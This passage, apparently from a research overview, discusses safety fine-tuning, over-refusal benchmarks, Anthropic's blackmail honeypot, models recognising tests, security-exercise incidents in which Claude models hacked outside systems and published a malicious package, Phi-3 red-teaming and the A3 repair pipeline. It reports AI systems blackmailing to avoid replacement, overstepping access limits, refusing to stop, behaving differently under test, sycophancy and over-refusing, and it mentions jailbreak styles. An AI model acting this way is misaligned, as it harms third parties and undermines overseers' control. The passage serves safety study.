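| Random half, mixed 1:1 | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

Mixing in harmless prompts recovered much of the lost compliance but raised the failure rate by 2 to 6 points. It didn't restore the original behaviour, and across two test sets the mixed models still refused 30% to 51% of the jailbreak-like harmless prompts at 8 billion parameters and 52% to 72% at 3 billion. Choosing the hardest prompts made the mixed models safer but more likely to refuse these harmless prompts, so difficulty alone is a poor way to select data.

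On WildGuardMix, another set of harmful prompts, the 8B model's failure rate was 3.2% before training, 2.9% with the hardest half and 4.4% with the random half. These figures contradict Gupta and colleagues' statement that failure rates on all three safety tests stayed well below the untrained model's after mixing. Most of the measured improvement was on prompts from the same collection as the training data.

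The method saves the work of writing responses, but it still needs a large pool of attacks. The training set is small, but building it takes a lot of computation. Finding the 2,388 usable prompts took 320,000 responses and 960,000 verdicts from judge models. For a policy such as the political one, the developer would also need judges that can distinguish what the policy allows from what it forbids, since the usual ones don't.

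### FalseReject

Harmless prompts that look dangerous are also available ready-made in *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which has about 16,000 of them in 44 categories, with responses for training. One language model wrote each prompt and tried to make it look harmful, while another judged whether it was harmful. The dataset includes only prompts that at least one model from a test group refused and that a final check found harmless. People reviewed the 1,100 test prompts but not the 15,000 used for training.

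Each training response distinguishes a safe reading of the request from an unsafe one, answers the safe reading and explains the concern about the unsafe one. The researchers added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones and trained base models on the mixture. The table compares these models with models trained on the general examples alone. A response is "useful" if it answers the harmless request at least in part, and "safe" if it refuses or gives only harmless help.

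| Model and general data | Useful, FalseReject test | Useful, OR-Bench hard subset | Safe, SORRY-Bench | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, instructions | 57.4% → 98.8% | 44.6% → 64.7% | 94.7% → 95.6% | 51.3 → 51.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 65.5% → 99.2% | 53.3% → 77.5% | 91.8% → 94.7% | 68.6 → 72.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 97.3% → 100% | 98.3% → 100% | 32.9% → 97.8% | 81.4 → 82.5 |
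| Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning | 96.7% → 100% | 97.8% → 99.9% | 44.4% → 96.7% | 91.9 → 90.9 |

The models trained on reasoning data became much safer even though every added prompt was harmless, probably because the responses also explain what the model should not help with. By contrast, harmless examples in the political training only protected existing behaviour.

The Llama model trained on instructions improved by 41 points on FalseReject's own test but by 20 on OR-Bench, so part of the gain probably reflects familiarity with the dataset's style. The scoring also favours that style, because an answer that helps with one reading of a prompt and warns about another counts as a success whether the prompt is harmless or harmful. A deployer with a policy on one topic can use FalseReject to reduce refusals caused by alarming words, but needs its own pairs to teach the model the line between informing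 and persuading.

### Changing the policy

Suppose a school uses the political model as a civics tutor and then decides that pupils may ask for one-sided speeches for classroom debates. Some of the 40,000 refusals would now train the model to refuse requests the school allows. The team kept each prompt's subtopic, aim and persona, which would help to find the affected examples, but these labels don't separate a classroom exercise from a real campaign. The school would need new pairs that show the difference, such as a debate speech on a referendum and a leaflet aimed at voters in the same referendum.

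The old tests would also count correct answers as mistakes, so both halves of the held-out set need revision. A small replacement set would measure recall too imprecisely. With 1,539 prompts on the harmful side, a recall near 90% has a margin of error of about ±1.5 points. With 200 prompts, the margin is about ±4 points, as large as the loss of recall that the matched pairs caused. Having one person check all 3,078 prompts would cost roughly $260 to $2,100 at the labelling prices given earlier. The check is worthwhile because one of the paper's two published pairs includes a question about a 2019 military coup in Pakistan that never happened.

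Then the school needs a new training run, which should start from the original Qwen3-8B. If the run started from the tuned model and used that as the frozen copy, the KL term would preserve the refusals the school wants to remove. If the original model also refuses something the new policy allows, the developer has to train it on good answers with ordinary SFT. The developer also has to choose a new stopping point for each run, because further training sometimes reduced false refusals but increased harmful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues used a single GPU but had no reliable record of training time, so the price of a run is unknown. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) adjusted the model's internal activations as it generated text, which changed its political refusals without retraining.

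Adding a second topic takes more work than changing which requests the model refuses within one topic. López-Ávila and colleagues used the same pipeline to produce between 37,000 and 41,000 refusals about religion. More than half of the 40,476 harmful items in the religion pairs carried persona labels from the politics data, an error that someone would have to investigate before training. The team had not yet built the matching tests for religion, so there are no results for a second topic.

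## Training Claude not to blackmail

The political training taught Qwen3-8B which requests to refuse, but this does little to prevent harm that nobody has requested. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem in 2025. Its models had begun to work as agents, reading files, sending emails and using other software tools without a person approving each step. In tests of such work, they sometimes chose a harmful action on their own. Anthropic's attempts to correct this are unusually informative about evaluation overfitting because its researchers compared the results of training a model on near-copies of the test with those of training it separately on very different data.

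### The blackmail test

The test comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at an invented company, and its system prompt gives it a goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is changing direction and that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it that afternoon with a system that has the opposite goal. It also learns that Johnson is having an affair. The researchers ruled out honest alternatives by having colleagues already fail to change Johnson's mind and making the chief executive unreachable in time. The model can accept its replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

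The researchers ran this scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. Opus 4's safety report had given a rate of 84% for an earlier version of the scenario, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*. No model blackmailed him when the emails contained neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals. A system prompt that forbade using personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's rate only to 37%.

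The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more often, so these figures don't estimate how often a deployed model would blackmail someone. The researchers knew of no such case in real use. But all the models tested had been through safety training, and it had not prevented the behaviour.

### Safety data without tools

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour. Claude's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other purposes, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety data might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the gap is largely responsible.

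Almost all the safety data for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough while people used the models mainly for chatting. When people began using them as agents, the data no longer covered what the models did. Unlike a policy change, this upkeep problem didn't make any of the old examples wrong.

Two observations support the explanation. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, reports that a scaled-down version of the company's post-training, focused on safety data, only slightly reduced misaligned behaviour in a small Claude model. The improvement levelled off early, so more of the same training would probably not have solved the problem. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in a related test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treats the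 prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI usually go.

Anthropic later put this more bluntly on the social network X. Its statement, quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for a gap in the safety data, since nobody has trained a Claude model without such text. Side effects of other training could also be a cause. The researchers ruled them out partly because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that experiment used only harmlessness tasks, without the usual training in coding or mathematics.

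### Training on near-copies of the test

For most of their experiments on chat data, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 further and measured its average rate of misaligned behaviour on three honeypots, invented situations in which the model can do something wrong. One was the blackmail scenario, and in the other two the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic finished pretraining Sonnet 4 before publishing the blackmail study, so the pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the test.

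The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the test, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected Claude's responses and used a judge model to keep only those in which Claude did nothing wrong. Supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the reward model from Claude's chat training worked even less well.

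Next, the researchers changed how the model wrote the responses by adding an instruction, which they removed before training, as ThinkSafe does with refusals. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave the final decision to people.

In two published excerpts, both models behave well, but only the response with the added instruction spends much of its length on the reasons. The excerpt without the instruction comes from a scenario in which staff suggest that an AI at a ship repair business should sabotage a rival system. The response discusses vessel safety at length and rejects sabotage near the end. In the other scenario, the AI could falsify performance data. The response with the instruction explains why that would be wrong, admits that the metric is unfair, and looks for a proper way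 to object.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary safe responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, responses that reason about values | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The datasets in the second and third rows are nearly equal in size, with similar scenarios and the same correct choice, so the improvement from 15% to 3% must come largely from the content of the responses. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results. The reasoning in these responses is the explanation that a user sees, since the researchers had switched off the model's separate thinking text.

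The SFT loss may partly explain the difference. A transcript averages about 3,000 tokens, and if the response mostly continues the ordinary task, very few of those tokens concern the unethical option. A response that explains the choice contains many more relevant tokens. This is consistent with the refusal experiments, in which rationales that named the requested act worked better than generic ones.

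Kutasov and colleagues used SFT because it let them compare many versions of a dataset quickly. They report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning. Later work on a Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint automated the search through dataset versions.

### Advice for someone else's dilemma

The last row of the table is the "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, with no tools and no interests of its own at stake. In the published example, a security architect at an electricity grid complains that attacks now move faster than people can approve countermeasures. Staff must authorise any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network, a rule introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number, asks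 what caused the earlier failure, and suggests letting the system take small, reversible measures immediately while people still approve the larger ones.

That conversation is roughly 1,200 tokens long. If it is typical, 3 million tokens amount to about 2,500 conversations, close to the 2,000 preference pairs that did most of the work in the Egida experiments. The dataset is small, but each conversation took several steps to produce:

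1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of how the model should think and behave, into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude compare the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the response to fit it better.

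To find out which steps mattered, the researchers left some out. When they skipped step 4, which improved the prompts, the misalignment rate was 2% instead of 1%, a difference within the margin of error. When they skipped step 6, the final rewrite of the answers, it was 19%, barely better than the untrained model's 22%. Training on advice conversations therefore achieved very little when the answers were left as first drafts.

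This result doesn't show what the rewriting improved. A second draft may contain better ethical reasoning, but it may also be longer or more consistent, and the researchers don't separate these effects. Sonnet 4 wrote the data it was trained on, because it had behaved better than the more capable Opus 4. The rewritten answers may therefore also have benefited from being self-written, an advantage seen in the work on reasoning models.

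This data looks very different from the test in form, as Kutasov and colleagues emphasise, but its content is closer. They began by telling the model they were worried that an AI would take extreme action to advance its interests, and asking it for relevant principles from the constitution. The grid example is about how much an automated system should do without human approval. The training carried over from giving advice to taking action, which is an important result, but the data still dealt with much the same moral question as the test.

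### Constitution documents and stories

If the model falls back on pretraining when its safety data has a gap, a developer can also try to change what it falls back on. Kutasov and colleagues tried this with synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained a base model on documents that Claude had written in the style of pretraining text, then used a general set of transcripts to teach it to chat. They trained a comparison model the same way but without the documents.

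Some documents discussed the constitution. To keep them varied, Claude first listed about 100 types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided these into several thousand subtypes. It then drafted documents of each subtype, a fresh copy of the model rewrote them, and a scoring step removed the poor ones. The instructions were to include critical and neutral documents as well as favourable ones, and not to invent facts or use overused names such as Chen and Johnson.

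Others were stories about AI systems that behave well. They weren't about blackmail, and many involved nothing more than a difficult conversation. The narration described the character's reasons and state of mind, for example how it set boundaries or handled criticism of itself. Adding about 12,000 of these stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and other honeypot failures by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

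The best large mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Advice conversations reached 1%, but the two results can't be compared directly to judge whether documents work less well. The 65% is the rate on the blackmail test alone for a base model with only general chat training, whereas the advice experiment started from a finished chat model that averaged 22% over three tests. The researchers built a document collection of more than 300 million tokens, 100 times the size of the advice dataset, and blackmail was still declining as they added more.

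Training an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU would take about 6 minutes for 3 million tokens and 10 hours for 300 million, by the compute estimate used for the Egida models. At $2 an hour, the larger run would cost about $20. That excludes using Claude to write and rewrite every document, and designing and testing the instructions. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models or what it spent. The method also starts from a base model, so a developer who has only a finished chat model would have to repeat the chat training.

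The researchers checked whether the model had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled more of its content also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. But models answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think", and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. The gap matters because the blackmail test gives the model another name, and Sonnet 4 had behaved worse under other names.

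The model learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same material in question-and-answer form. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas chat training on unfamiliar facts may teach it to make things up when asked. They say they don't fully understand the effect.

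### Unused tools and later reinforcement learning

The simplest change was to the reinforcement learning tasks, most of which consisted of a harmful request or a jailbreak with little or no system prompt. The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts but left the user's message unchanged. Although the tools were of no use for the task, the model improved faster on the honeypots when its training included these versions. In the introduction to the post, the researchers say this "substantially reduced" misaligned behaviour, while in the results section they call the improvement small but significant. The second description fits the reported experiment better.

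Chat models may therefore learn to associate safe behavior partly with the chat format, and a list of tools may be enough to weaken that association. Adding tool descriptions to existing safety examples is an easy precaution for a developer whose chatbot is about to gain access to email or a customer database.

Later training can undo safety fine-tuning, so the researchers also tested how long the gains lasted. They trained four versions of a small Claude model. One was trained only on general chat and agent data, while the other three were also trained on the constitution documents, followed by different kinds of chat data. All four then went through reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. The versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead through the end of training on the honeypots, the questions about the constitution and a broader audit.

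The gains survived later training that also aimed at safety, which is a favourable case. This does not show that they would survive long training for success at coding. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

### How a better score can make a test less useful

On honeypot scores alone, the advice data's only advantage over 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios was its smaller size. A held-out evaluation, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, showed another advantage. In this assessment, an auditor model sets up a wide range of situations and tries to draw out bad behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall result. The models trained on test-like scenarios showed no improvement on the assessment's measures of misaligned behaviour, although their honeypot scores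 had fallen.

Training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test therefore made the test misleading. Before training, a high blackmail rate was a sign of a wider fault in how the model handled conflicts between its goals and other people's interests. Training lowered the rate to near 1% but left much of the fault, so anyone who then ran the test might conclude that the model was safe to use as an agent. The model improved slightly in one kind of situation, but the developer lost a way of detecting the fault in others.

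A released model showed a similar pattern. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but according to Kutasov and colleagues, it misbehaved in situations far from its training data much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison supports the experiment's result but is weak evidence on its own.

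A model can also improve its test score by recognising the test. In the 2025 study, Anthropic told Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed in 55.1% of those it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test. If those rates stayed the same, a model that learned only to recognise every test would cut its blackmail rate in tests from 55.1% to 6.5% without behaving any better in real use. What a model writes about its situation may not drive its behaviour, so this calculation shows only how large the effect could be.

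Sonnet 4.5 shows some evidence of the effect. Fortune (2025), citing Anthropic's technical report on the model (its system card), reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found internal signals that became active during the blackmail emails and seemed to represent that the emails were artificial. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing such signals increased misaligned behaviour in some cases. The system card doesn't show whether training on test-like scenarios caused this recognition, but thousands of examples with the same structure would give a model many chances to learn it.

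### The claim of a perfect score

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail evaluation. The press took this to mean the company had solved the problem.

Haiku 4.5, the first model on that list, is a poor example. It had trained on scenarios like the test, and Anthropic declined to publish its full results when it released the model in 2025. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the explanation from the system card. Haiku 4.5 had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests, and the suite consisted of many variants of only three stories, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent behaviour in a real situation. In 2026, the company nevertheless used the model's score as the start of its record of success.

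The evidence is better for Opus 4.5 and later models, which Anthropic did not train on the test-like scenarios. Even so, a model that never blackmails in 100 runs, the number the original study used for each model, could still have a true rate as high as about 3% on those prompts. Kutasov and colleagues also say that a zero result does not guarantee safety in other situations.

All these results are also self-reported. Anthropic trained the models, designed most of the tests, used its own models as judges and sells the product. It published the code for the original blackmail test, and the post on training includes many of the prompts, but outsiders cannot repeat the training on Claude without its weights and data. The company did publish findings that reflect badly on its choices, including the failure of its first remedy. It is unknown whether advice conversations would work as well on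 Llama or Qwen, and the researchers warn that other base models may respond differently.

### Keeping the test apart from the training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, calls this kind of overfitting "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. According to the report, a developer can cause it by training directly on a test, but also by trying one remedy after another and keeping whichever scores best, even if the training data contains no test prompts.

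The company describes keeping the training data, the test used to compare remedies and the final check separate, like the training, validation and test sets in ordinary machine learning. When an audit or monitoring of real use reveals a fault, the researchers build a small, fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to compare remedies. The training data comes from a different source and should not resemble the test. The researchers don't use the audits and monitoring to train the model or choose a remedy, so these can show whether the remedy worked more widely. In the blackmail experiments, the honeypots were the fixed test, the advice conversations were the training data and the alignment assessment was the outside check.

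Anthropic says it built no near-copies of its alignment tests for training Mythos Preview. For subtle faults, it tries to find the cause before choosing a remedy. For example, its models began refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. The researchers found that an imbalance between existing safety datasets had made the model react to certain stylistic features. They corrected the balance without adding any examples about safety research. They did not try to fix some other faults because they had not studied the causes well enough.

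This discipline takes time. The remedy for blackmail took several months to develop, and a small company with a misbehaving chatbot can rarely wait that long. Sometimes it can train directly on the failing prompts instead. Kutasov and colleagues consider this sensible when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, and the risk report takes the same view of simple problems such as refusing the wrong requests. If the fault occurs only on the kind of prompt where the developer observed it, fixing it there fixes it entirely, and the test still measures what the developer cares about.

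It is hard to tell whether a fault is narrow. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives out another customer's prescription when a user claims to be a nurse. That claim may be the only trigger, or any claim of authority may work. Before training, the developer could test the chatbot with users who claim to be a police officer, a relative or a manager from head office. If it gives out the prescription every time, training it on examples about nurses will improve its score on nurses and hide the larger problem.

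The separation also weakens with use. Anthropic doesn't train on its audits directly, but it corrects the problems they find, and each round of corrections fits the next model a little more closely to the existing audits. The report rated the risk of such overfitting in Mythos Preview as low. It also says that the most worrying behaviour in early trials came to light when employees used the model for complex work, not through the evaluation suite.

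### Failures that the audits missed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. Each model was prompted to find a hidden piece of information on an invented company's machine and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

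The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning described the internet around it as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the outputs from the incident one at a time to separate copies of the same model, they judged 79% to come from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real after about 1 in 100 of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and writes that it found no warning of misalignment this severe in its audits before release.

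The incidents don't contradict the perfect blackmail score, since no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic also found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond the exercise or trying to hide what they did. But the incidents resemble the original test, in which the model has a goal that it cannot reach by acceptable means. In one incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, then tried to abandon the task but could not because of another configuration error. It then broke into someone else's machine. Learning not to blackmail had evidently not made these models generally willing to stop.

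The incidents also weaken the evidence for the new training methods. The main evidence that the advice data had changed behaviour widely was its result on the automated audit, and a later version of that audit missed what Mythos 5 would do. The audit may still have ranked the experimental models correctly, since a test can do that and still miss a serious fault in all of them. But a good result on the audit now gives much less assurance that a model is safe.

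Models' belief that they were in a simulation had opposite effects in the two settings. Opus 4 blackmailed less when it described its situation as a test. In a simulated repeat of the security exercise, the newest models took severely harmful actions only when they reasoned that the environment was fake. Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks take place in simulations, which may have made the models too quick to assume they are in one. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's suspicion of being tested always makes its results look better.

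The length of the runs, about 10 to 34 hours of activity each, may also have mattered. When the researchers inserted a reminder to leave unnamed systems alone, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three turns of its own work followed. Single-exchange safety examples don't cover this situation, and Anthropic is now extending its tests to runs of thousands of turns. The first gap in its data opened when chat models were given tools, and this one seems to have opened as agents began to work for longer.

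### Safety training left out for usability

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it identified a decision that probably contributed. It had prepared some reinforcement learning tasks to teach the model to respect limits. In one type, the researchers used a legitimate restriction to make an ordinary task impossible, and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and left the restriction alone.

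Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. That version's alignment scores were slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers the choice a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of laziness.

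A later experiment supports this view. Starting from a checkpoint halfway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a new branch with a larger set of such tasks. They then scored biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the new branch 2.8.

Newer models also did better in the simulated repeats of the incidents, though they had many other changes in their training.

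| Simulated test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action in a security exercise | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to break out of a restricted environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |

The rates depend heavily on the automated auditor, which tries to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic advises against reading them as rates for real use.

The decision about Mythos 5 shows how a developer can underestimate the value of safety data. Employees noticed during the trial period that the model was less useful, but the data helped in rare situations that the tests did not include. A comparison of the two versions was therefore likely to favour leaving the data out.

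Anthropic has since expanded its standard pre-release tests to include security exercises that have no permitted solution. Its expanded training includes deliberately impossible tasks that reward the model for stopping. These tasks resemble the security exercises more closely than the advice conversations resembled the blackmail test, so a good score on the exercises will be weaker evidence that a model has learned when to stop in general.

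## Repairing one reported failure at a time

Developers more often work through complaints one by one than spend months finding a remedy, as Anthropic did for blackmail. When someone reports a bad response, the developer adds examples that correct it, trains the model again, and repeats the process for the next report. Microsoft documented this process in 2024 for its Phi-3 models. By 2026, researchers had built software that automates most of it, starting from a single bad response.

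### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Phi-3 is a family of small models with 3.8, 7 and 14 billion parameters. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) describe five stages that Microsoft repeated to make the models safer:

1. The model team collected public safety datasets and built new ones for faults that the company's red team had reported.
2. It mixed these with general preference data and trained the models with SFT and DPO.
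3. It tested several versions for safety and quality, and chose release candidates.
4. The red team attacked the candidates.
5. The test results and the red team's findings determined what the next round of data should cover.

The red team worked independently of the training team. It took its harm categories from a company-wide standard, so these did not always match the categories in the training data. Its members posed as ordinary users who ask for harmful content directly, and as moderately skilled attackers who use public jailbreaks or encoded text. The red team used GPT-4 for some of the longer conversations, and people checked the automatic scores. The training team used GPT-4 to rewrite responses in the public datasets and borrowed Bianchi and colleagues' method of turning questions into commands.

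After several rounds (Haider and colleagues don't say how many), the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to the red team's prompts. The researchers conclude that repeated rounds address more risks than a single fine-tuning job can, but they didn't test this, because they compared the models only before the cycle and after several rounds, not after just one. The red team's findings had also guided the training data, so the 75% reduction partly reflects fixes to faults Microsoft already knew about.

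The final models refused many harmless requests. The table gives their results on XSTest, along with those of two competing models.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Llama 3 refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and only a fifth as many of the safe ones, although the paper describes it as comparable and only slightly better. The paper doesn't give the false refusal rates from before the cycle, so it is unclear how much the safety training contributed to them.

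The cycle also left known faults in place. A later model, Phi-3.5-MoE, usually refused direct requests and common jailbreaks in the four languages tested. But the red team could still get it to produce violent content, fake news and hate speech, even in English, by role-playing over several turns.

### From one bad response to a dataset

In each round of such a cycle, people have to work out how far a fault extends, decide what the model should do instead and build a dataset. Some of this is easy to automate for jailbreaks. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), one model invents attacks and another trains on refusals to those that succeed. In *A3* (2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton automated the loop for other faults too. Their system, the Automated Alignment Agent, came out of a research programme run by Anthropic.

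A3 starts from one conversation in which the model misbehaved. A language model forms the first hypothesis by describing what in the query might have caused the failure. Each hypothesis defines a category of queries that should produce the same failure. A new hypothesis can differ from an existing one by at most two changes, in topic or structure. Before proposing a new hypothesis, the agent receives all earlier ones with sample queries and failure rates, so it can pursue the changes that worked.

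The pharmacy's chatbot trusted a user who claimed to be a nurse. One hypothesis might be that claiming to be a doctor also works, and another that either claim works better when the user says the matter is urgent. Measuring the failure rates would then show how broad the fault is.

For each hypothesis, the system generates 20 harmful queries, then replaces their harmful elements to make 20 benign ones. In a benign version, the nurse might ask for the pharmacy's opening hours. Zhang and colleagues ran ten rounds for each fault, with five or six hypotheses per round. That gives 50 to 60 hypotheses and 2,000 to 2,400 queries per fault, about the size of the small safety datasets in the earlier experiments.

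They tested A3 on three faults:

| Fault | Harmful queries | Benign queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) | The user rejects a correct answer | The user corrects a wrong answer |
| Political bias | The user raises a political topic on which the model should present several views | The user asks a factual or apolitical question |
| Nesting jailbreaks | Several simple jailbreaks surround a harmful request | The same patterns surround a safe request |

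The benign queries test for false refusals and other overcorrections. A model that has learned never to back down will also reject valid corrections, and one that has learned political balance may hedge on plain facts. A3 counts both errors as false positives.

### Splitting the data by hypothesis

A3 uses about 70% of the data for training, 20% to compare training runs and 10% for a final test. The training and comparison queries come from the same hypotheses. The final test uses other hypotheses, and the agent can reserve the most complicated or unusual ones for it.

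If the agent shuffled all the queries together instead, the training data would contain similar queries for nearly every test query about a supposed nurse. The model could then score well just by learning to treat nurses as suspicious. Egida guards against the same problem by holding out whole topics and attack styles, but this required sorting the requests by hand first, whereas A3 produces the categories and the queries together.

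The held-out hypotheses are still less independent than a test from another source, because the same agent wrote all the hypotheses from the same bad response. The final test is also small, with five or six hypotheses (a tenth of 50 to 60) and 100 to 120 harmful queries in total. At a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, and the real uncertainty is larger because queries from the same hypothesis resemble each other.

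### Training to a target

A3 then makes 30 attempts to train the model, using SFT with LoRA. Between attempts, the agent can change the rank and other LoRA settings, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the share of general data and the weight on each hypothesis. The general prompts come from DOLCI, a public collection. The target model answered them before any safety training, so this data teaches it to keep its existing behaviour.

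The researchers set two limits: a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests. The agent had to keep false positives as low as possible within those limits. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses. Its instructions stated whether each query was harmful and what a good response would do, which made the judgement easier.

Most of the experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. Zhang and colleagues also used other researchers' published tests for sycophancy and political neutrality. Lower scores are better on the sycophancy test, and higher scores are better on the rest.

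| Test | Original Qwen | After sycophancy repair | After political repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 68.0% | 42.0% | – |
| Political neutrality | 45.7% | – | 70.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 52.9% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.5% | 33.5% | 31.2% |

Both repairs carried over to data that A3 had not generated. But the sycophancy result looks much better on A3's own test, where the tuned model failed on 5.3% of harmful queries from held-out hypotheses and mishandled 1.1% of the benign ones. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so overfitting does not explain the whole gap between 5.3% and 42%. A developer who saw only the 5.3% figure would think the fault had almost disappeared.

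The capability scores are too imprecise to confirm that losses stayed within the 1% limit. Each has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a half-point drop on MMLU-Pro could mean no loss or a loss well above the limit. Checking the limit would take a much larger test.

### Simpler ways to build the mixture

Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with a fixed recipe of 15% general data and 85% generated queries, using hand-tuned settings. They tried five versions of the recipe, with harmful queries making up between 10% and 90% of the generated part. They report that A3 did better than these mixtures but show the results only in graphs. A3 also had 30 attempts and the fixed recipe had five, so some of A3's advantage may come from the extra attempts rather than better choices.

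Another method started with ten times as many prompts as needed and kept the 10% that drew the worst responses. After training on corrected responses to those prompts, the model still failed on 19% of the nesting jailbreaks in the comparison set and 12.7% of those in the final test, both well above the 5% limit. This agrees with Gupta and colleagues' finding that difficulty alone is a poor way to select data. However, the lower failure rate on the final test suggests that the held-out hypotheses were not harder in this case.

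The researchers also trained on an existing sycophancy dataset by Wei and colleagues, which raised the failure rate on both of A3's test sets and lowered performance on an outside test. They conclude that A3's data is more comprehensive. However, they used the training settings that A3 had found for its own data, which may have put the older dataset at a disadvantage.

### Twenty examples in the prompt

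A developer can also put examples of good behaviour in the prompt instead of changing the weights. A3 has an option in which the agent chooses 20 such examples from its dataset. On the held-out sycophancy queries, the prompted model failed 35% of the time and the fine-tuned model 5.3%. Prompting also led to slightly more false positives, 2.3% compared with 1.1%. A program that writes detailed instructions did better than the 20 examples on sycophancy but worse in some other settings.

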